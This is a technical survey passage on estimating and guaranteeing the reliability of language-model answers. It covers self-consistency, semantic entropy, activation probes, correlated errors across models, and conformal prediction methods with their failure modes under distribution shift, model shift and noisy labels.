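Repeated sampling first became popular as a way to improve accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write out its reasoning many times, discarded the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. In one example, a cyclist stops twice on a 60-mile trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. When the model always picked the most probable next token, it left out the second stop and answered 40. Both sampled solutions shown in the paper gave the right answer, 25.

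Taking the most common answer from 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the solution's length-adjusted probability gave almost the same result (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

The share of samples that agreed with the most common answer also correlated strongly with accuracy, so the researchers suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence. They described the method as a "self-ensemble" of one model. The method needs final answers that software can compare directly, such as numbers.

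### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, extended the idea to answers in free text. They used a single model because training several large ones is usually too expensive. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a smaller language model judges.
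3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

If an API does not return token probabilities, the share of answers in each group can replace them. For ten answers in groups of seven, two and one, the semantic entropy is

−0.7 log 0.7 − 0.2 log 0.2 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.80 nats

The entropy is zero if ten answers all have the same meaning and 2.30 nats if each has a different meaning. In an example from the paper, a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy is 0.94 nats if every wording counts separately and 0.33 nats if answers with the same meaning are grouped.

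The 2023 paper's formula for estimating entropy from samples gives every group equal weight. For groups of seven, two and one answers, it gives 1.42 nats, although the entropy of three outcomes cannot exceed 1.10 nats. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) instead weights each group by its probability, as in the calculation above.

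Kuhn and colleagues tested the 30-billion-parameter OPT model on trivia questions. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83, though counting the distinct meanings reached 0.79. Across six chat models and five datasets in the 2024 study, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true after seeing alternatives it has sampled.

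Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to paragraphs. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and, for each claim, had a language model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy across each claim's questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true.

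The grouping step can cause false alarms. When the model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the software put them in separate groups because the year does not imply the day. This made the semantic entropy high even though the answers did not conflict.

### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They say it does not help with errors a model makes consistently. Ten samples can also miss some variation, since a model that gives a different answer 5% of the time will produce ten identical answers in about 60% of tests (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

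Models make some errors consistently even when they can produce the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) collected questions that models answered correctly with one prompt and wrongly with another. Many of the wrong answers had high probability and low semantic entropy. In *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of the false answers that models gave despite knowing the right one were given with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Sampling again with the same prompt would seldom expose these errors, but changing the prompt might.

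*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tests models with repeated tries and with variants of each question. Its 544 prompts set tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each built from a question that at least one leading model got wrong in four tries. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

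A model can score high on single tries and still have many such failures. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The top five models solved every family when they needed only one success in several tries, so most of their remaining failures were probably inconsistent, the kind that repeated answers can reveal. But Kelly and colleagues measured reliability, not whether any uncertainty score predicted the failures. The result also provides little evidence about obscure facts, because the questions were elementary and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception.

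### Where semantic entropy stands in 2026

Semantic entropy is less prominent in newer comparisons. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods in *The Origins of Stochasticity* and ranked Deg and EigV first. Like semantic entropy, both use repeated answers, but they score how similar each pair is instead of sorting answers into strict groups. Deg is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, with a similarity of 1 within groups and 0 between them, Deg is 1 − (49 + 4 + 1)/100 = 0.46. EigV is a soft count of the number of meanings, which is 3 in this example.

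The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on trivia questions.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BSDetector | Repeated answers plus the model's own assessment | 0.723 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.710 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.699 |
| Deg | Repeated answers | 0.699 |
| EigV | Repeated answers | 0.699 |
| Stated confidence | One answer | 0.577 |

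On this test, repeated sampling had no advantage over the token probabilities of a single answer, which require far less computation. Deg and semantic entropy were equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Deg had a lower calibration error (0.50 against 0.66), which helped its overall rank because Ou and colleagues averaged seven metrics. Both errors are very large, and a correction fitted on held-out data would probably remove most of the difference. The overall ranking covers only models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

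Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, compared seven measures on four small Llama and Qwen models and three sets of questions, with people judging which answers were right. Semantic entropy came first in none of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Four kinds of measure came first three times each: the probability of the answer, stated confidence, P(True), and the share of sampled answers that did not contradict the main one. With only about 100 answers per combination, many of these wins could be due to chance, but there is no sign that any one measure works best everywhere.

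### When the judge is wrong

Such comparisons require judging which answers are right. Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 of them (91%) used software for this, such as a language model or a count of overlapping words. Only 14 of those 61 had checked the software against human judgments.

Even random mistakes by the judge make good measures look worse. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the judge mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If a measure's true AUROC is A, the judge's labels give

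0.81A + 0.01(1 − A) + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.8A + 0.1

The first term covers pairs that the judge labels correctly, the second covers pairs where it reverses both labels, and the third covers pairs whose answers are really both right or both wrong. A perfect measure's score drops from 1 to 0.9, while a useless one's stays at 0.5.

Real judges make systematic mistakes, which can also change the ranking. An overlap count may mark long answers wrong for using extra words, and long answers tend to have low probability. A measure based on probability then scores higher because it predicts the judge's mistakes. The table shows the AUROC values Ilia and Aziz found on trivia questions. They grouped the automated judges by how well their verdicts matched a person's.

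| Measure and model | Human judge | Good judges | Middling judges | Poor judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, Llama 8B (best of seven) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Share not contradicted, Qwen 7B (best) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Entropy without grouping, Qwen 7B (worst) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

With poor judges, the worst measure for Qwen 7B appeared nearly perfect, which is a reason for caution about the early results too. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3 on a standard scale, and Ilia and Aziz rated that rule as middling for Llama 8B. However, Kuhn's team got similar results with other rules, and Farquhar's team checked their automated verdicts against people's.

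### Reading uncertainty from activations

Repeated answers multiply the cost of every question. A probe needs only one pass through the model. If h is the list of activations at some layer, a typical probe for yes-or-no labels computes

1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on examples with known labels. As the gap between internal signals and stated confidence suggests, activations can contain information about accuracy that a model's text does not convey. What the probe measures depends on the labels.

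The simplest label for training a probe is whether the model answered correctly. Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe to predict this from each model's final activations, and it averaged an AUROC of 0.687, well below semantic entropy's 0.790. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. The comparison put the probe at some disadvantage, because each dataset supplied only 400 training questions and even the smaller models have thousands of activations per layer.

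Semantic entropy probes, which Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, are trained to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low. Training requires repeated answers to each question but no answer key, and the trained probe estimates the entropy from a single answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the probes as a way to get the same signal with less computation. Kossen's team found that they transferred to unfamiliar datasets better than probes trained on correctness. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss the errors that a model repeats every time.

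In 2024, Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce, from uncertainty inherent in the text. They used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If a small model's next-token prediction is uncertain and the larger model's is confident, the small model's uncertainty is probably epistemic. Linear probes on the small model's activations accurately predicted when the larger model would be more confident, and probes trained on one kind of text also worked on others. This suggests that a single network can contain some of the information that an ensemble's disagreement is meant to provide. However, this method counts uncertainty as irreducible whenever the larger model is uncertain too, even if more knowledge could reduce it.

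Probes can also work before the model has answered. In 2025, Cencerrado and colleagues trained them on activations from the question alone. Probes trained on trivia carried over to other factual datasets but did poorly on maths, perhaps because success there depends on reasoning the model has not yet done. A developer who uses a probe therefore needs to test it on the kind of questions it will be used on. Users of a commercial API usually can't use probes because they have no access to the activations.

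### Pooling models from different companies

Users can, however, ask several companies' models the same question. These models are trained separately, so they don't share the pretraining that makes fine-tuned copies of one model too similar. Their token probabilities can't be averaged directly because their vocabularies differ, but software can group their answers by meaning and apply the entropy split to the groups.

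Training models separately does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 2,485 pairs of models from the HELM leaderboard. When two models from different companies were both wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question. Coming from the same company raised the figure by only about two percentage points, while higher accuracy in either model raised it more.

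When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. For two equally accurate models, these figures imply that when one is wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer about 34% of the time. Comparing a model's answers with those of a second company's model would therefore reveal roughly two thirds of the first model's errors, but it would also raise false alarms whenever only the second model was wrong.

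Some of this agreement comes from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, even models with nothing else in common will choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each pair with the other models. Suppose two models answer a question five times each, which gives 25 pairings. One is wrong three times and picks B each time. The other is wrong four times and picks B twice and C twice. They give the same wrong answer in 6 pairings, and at least one is wrong in 23, so their agreement is 6/23, or 0.26. Both are wrong in 12 pairings. If the other models' wrong answers match half the time, the expected agreement is 12/23 × 0.5, which is also 0.26. This pair's errors would be no more alike than the question explains.

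*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models tested were wrong on six of them. On questions that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got wrong, each model's repeated answers mostly agreed, with average confidence of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. The sample was too small to show that the models chose the same wrong option more often than chance. But if both do choose the same wrong option on such questions, a user cannot detect the error by repeating the question or asking the other company's model.

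## Guarantees from held-out data

A developer who knows the right answers to some questions can measure how often a model is wrong at each level of confidence, including errors that other models share. Conformal prediction turns this measurement into a guarantee. It works with any confidence score, including token probabilities, stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers and a probe's output.

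Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the split version, which has four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is larger when answer y looks less plausible for question x, such as one minus the model's probability for y.
2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of n calibration questions, which must play no part in training the model or choosing the score.
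3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and α is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and an error rate of 10%, k = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.08. When the model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains the first two.

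### Why the coverage holds

The proof requires the calibration questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. Assume there are no ties, and rank the new question's score (for its right answer) among all n + 1 scores. The set contains the right answer exactly when this rank is at most k. By exchangeability, every rank from 1 to n + 1 is equally likely, so

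Pr(the set contains the right answer) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding up adds less than one to k, so coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For 99 questions, these bounds are 90% and 91%, and the exact value is 90/100. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the upper bound does not hold when there are ties, which can only raise coverage.

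The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as questions, but a developer has only one calibration set. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives how much coverage varies from one set to another. With 99 calibration examples, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points, and about 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. With 9,999 examples, the standard deviation is 0.3 points.

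The coverage guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality. If the scores were random numbers, coverage would still be 90%, but the average set for a four-option question would contain 3.6 options. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a fully calibrated model would not need the procedure, because one could add options in order of probability until their probabilities totalled 90%. Conformal prediction provides coverage even when the model is not that well calibrated, as is usually the case.

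### Sets of sampled answers

Software cannot score every possible free-text answer. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) therefore builds the set by sampling. The method draws one answer at a time and discards it if the model gave it too low a probability or it closely resembles an answer already in the set. Sampling stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 draws.

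The procedure has three thresholds, for similarity, quality and stopping. For each combination, Quach and colleagues count the calibration prompts on which the set contained no acceptable answer, and test whether the true failure rate could exceed the target. If the true rate equaled a target of 10%, 100 prompts would produce four or fewer failures 2.4% of the time and five or fewer 5.8% of the time. At a 5% significance level, a combination therefore passes with at most four failures. Testing many combinations requires a correction, because one of them might pass by luck. With the correction, at least 95% of calibration sets lead to thresholds that meet the target, which is a stronger guarantee than meeting it on average over calibration sets.

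In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those produced by drawing a fixed number of answers. But if none of the 20 draws is acceptable for 15% of questions, no choice of thresholds can bring the failure rate down to 10%. The user also receives several answers without learning which one is right.

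### Removing doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns a single answer with its least certain parts deleted. GPT-4 writes an answer, splits it into separate claims, and scores each claim by how many of five further answers contain it. The researchers label the claims for each calibration prompt as true or false, and software finds the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. If three true claims score 5, 4 and 2 and a false one scores 3, the threshold must be just above 3, so the true claim that scores 2 is deleted too.

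These per-prompt thresholds replace the scores in the proof. Using the 90th smallest of 99 thresholds leaves no false claims in at least 90% of new answers, on average.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers in each of three datasets. On biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to 80% and removed about half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, it produced a similar gain and removed about a tenth.

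A stricter target can remove much more. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions with a 90% target. On average, they kept only 24% of the claims using Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score, and 39% using a learned weighted combination of four scores.

They then let the target vary between questions, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reported the probability that each filtered answer was free of false claims. For a question about the shingles vaccine, filtering to a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while filtering to 63% removed almost nothing. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the answers were fully correct. An answer with a 63% guarantee is more useful than an empty one, though few readers would rely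 on it alone for a medical decision.

Empty answers can also make a method look more accurate than it is, because an answer with no claims has no false claims and so counts as correct. If 90 of 100 answers count as correct but 40 are empty, only 50 of the 60 non-empty answers are correct, or 83%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers and the accuracy of those answers separately. They gave models a reference text for each question and still found many empty or uninformative answers at high targets.

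A poor score can be replaced with a better one without much computation. Chen and colleagues found that a 184-million-parameter model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat large language models as a scorer, using less than a hundredth of the computation. The smaller model needs a reliable reference text, which a user asking an obscure question may not have.

Deleting an early step in a chain of reasoning can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee to such chains by using a graph that shows which claims depend on others. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice.

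### Answering selectively

Many developers would rather withhold a doubtful answer than edit it, so they need to control the error rate among the answers a system gives. For each uncertainty threshold, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted calibration answers. It then chooses the largest threshold whose bound meets the target error rate.

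If 10 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 8.3%, so the threshold meets a 10% target but not a 6% one. Even with no errors, it takes 59 accepted answers to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The bounds also need to allow for the number of thresholds tested, as with Quach's thresholds.

Accepting more answers can lower the error rate. If the most confident answer is wrong and the next nine are right, loosening the threshold to accept all ten lowers the error rate from 100% to 10%. Proofs that assume the error rate only rises as the threshold loosens therefore do not apply. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, give an exact counterexample to Linear Expectation Constraints, an earlier method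 that chose the largest threshold satisfying a condition on the calibration data. In their example, the true error rate exceeds the target even though all the data are independent draws from one source.

The replacement method starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data, then loosens it by a limited amount. The limit depends on a margin, which is the share of questions accepted multiplied by the gap between the target and actual error rates. Accepting half the questions with a 6% error rate, against a target of 10%, gives a margin of 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. With 999 calibration examples, the less restrictive of the two bounds lets the threshold move past at most 20 more examples, or 2% of the data. In tests on three question datasets, the method accepted more answers than the safe threshold alone but was conservative when the margin was small.

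A developer could instead train the model to abstain. In preliminary experiments, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that a model trained to abstain made fewer errors than the original model with an abstention threshold when both answered the same share of questions. The paper attributes this advantage to better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. This favours keeping the abstention decision outside the model, where a developer can change the permitted error rate without retraining.

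### An average over questions

A 90% guarantee is an average over questions, so the chance of a correct result can be lower for some of them. If a method covers 97.5% of common questions and 60% of rare ones, and a fifth of questions are rare, its average coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. Cherian and colleagues found such a gap in biographies, where Mohri and Hashimoto's method was less reliable for people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers.

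Calibrating each group separately solves the problem for groups that the developer defines in advance and has enough labelled examples for. Cherian and colleagues use a more flexible version that handles overlapping groups. It kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. Without strong assumptions about the data, a guarantee for every individual question is impractical, because the only prediction sets that satisfy it are too large to be useful.

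### When the questions change

Exchangeability fails if new questions differ from the calibration questions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calibrated 16 open models on one exam subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The target coverage was 90%. Every model fell well below it on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half.

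One correction gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. If medical questions are three times as common in use as in the calibration set, each medical score counts three times. This restores the guarantee if the weights are exact and only the mix of questions has changed. Lin, Li and colleagues estimate the weights by turning each prompt into a list of 384 numbers and training a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones. Their method requires the new prompts but not the answers.

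They also reserve some weight, equal to the largest weight of any calibration question, for an infinite score. Suppose nine of 99 calibration questions have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1. These weights add up to 180, and the reserve brings the total to 190, so the reserve is 5.3% of the total. To reach 90% of the total, the threshold has to be at about the 95th percentile of the weighted calibration scores. The sets therefore get larger when only a few calibration questions are relevant.

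The correction raised median coverage for every model and made the sets modestly larger. It helped most where ordinary conformal prediction had fallen furthest short. But it guarantees only 90% coverage minus a term for how much the scores still differ between the two subjects. Nobody can calculate that term without labelled answers from the new subject, so there is good reason to expect better coverage from the correction, but 90% is not guaranteed.

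False claims that resemble true ones are harder to correct for. When Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones, the share of fully correct answers dropped sharply below the target. When a quarter of the test claims were replacements, using the same proportion in the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. Using only a tenth left the share of fully correct answers far below the target.

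### When the model changes

The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the sampling temperature and the numerical precision of the weights, which engineers often reduce to save memory. They tested eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The table gives average coverage on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The target coverage was 90%.

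| Calibration settings | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Same as in use | 90.2% |
| Different, average of 11 settings | 63.9% |
| Different, worst setting | 50.8% |

Temperature has a large effect because it changes the probabilities that serve as scores. Suppose there are two options, and the right answer's logit is 2 lower than the other's. The right answer's probability is 0.27 at a temperature of 2 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. A threshold that keeps options above 0.1 therefore includes the right answer only at the higher temperature. The size of the effect varied across models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage.

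Calibrating with the settings in use avoids the problem. If the settings may vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating for each one and using the largest threshold, which guarantees coverage under all of them but gives larger sets. Users of a commercial API may not learn when the company changes the model or its precision, so they need to keep checking coverage on new labelled questions.

### Wrong labels

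A conformal guarantee applies to correctness as defined by the calibration labels. Random mistakes in those labels mostly make a method too cautious. If 95% of accepted claims are true and 10% of all labels are flipped, the apparent error rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14% rather than 5%, so the method tightens its threshold.

Two experiments confirm this. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims in image descriptions, flipped up to 15% of the calibration labels. The true error rate fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, but the system abstained in 77% of cases, up from 25%. *SCOPE* (2026), which applies selective answering to language models that judge pairs of responses, flipped up to 20% of the calibration labels. The error rate stayed below its 10% target, but in many tests the system accepted almost nothing.

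Systematic labelling mistakes are more dangerous. If a language model labels the calibration data and makes the same factual errors as the model under test, it will mark those false claims as true, and the filter will keep them. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their data themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier work by paid crowd workers. Cherian and colleagues needed thousands of labels and used GPT-3.5 to compare claims with reference answers, many of which a language model had written. Their guarantee therefore covers agreement with those references. Experts could check a random sample of the labels to estimate how far this agreement differs from the truth.

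### Compared with Bayesian coverage

Conformal coverage depends on exchangeability rather than on the correct prior and model that Bayesian coverage requires. A developer can often arrange exchangeability by drawing the calibration questions at random from real use. A developer can also test conformal coverage directly by labelling a fresh sample and counting how often the prediction sets contain the right answer.

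The conformal guarantee holds only on average over questions, whereas a correct posterior would give the right probability for each question given the data. Conformal prediction also does not distinguish ignorance from chance, since it may return both possible answers for a fair coin flip and for a yes-or-no question about a fact the model never learned.

The conditions are easiest to meet when one system handles many similar cases and people later establish the right answers. A hospital that uses a fixed open model to sort one type of report could label a few hundred recent cases, calibrate on them, and repeat this whenever the model or the mix of patients changes. An insurer classifying claims or a company routing support requests could do the same. A general chatbot has no stable population of questions, and for much of what it writes, nobody records whether it was right. Its developer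 could calibrate it for particular uses, such as questions about one company's documents, but the guarantee would cover only those uses.
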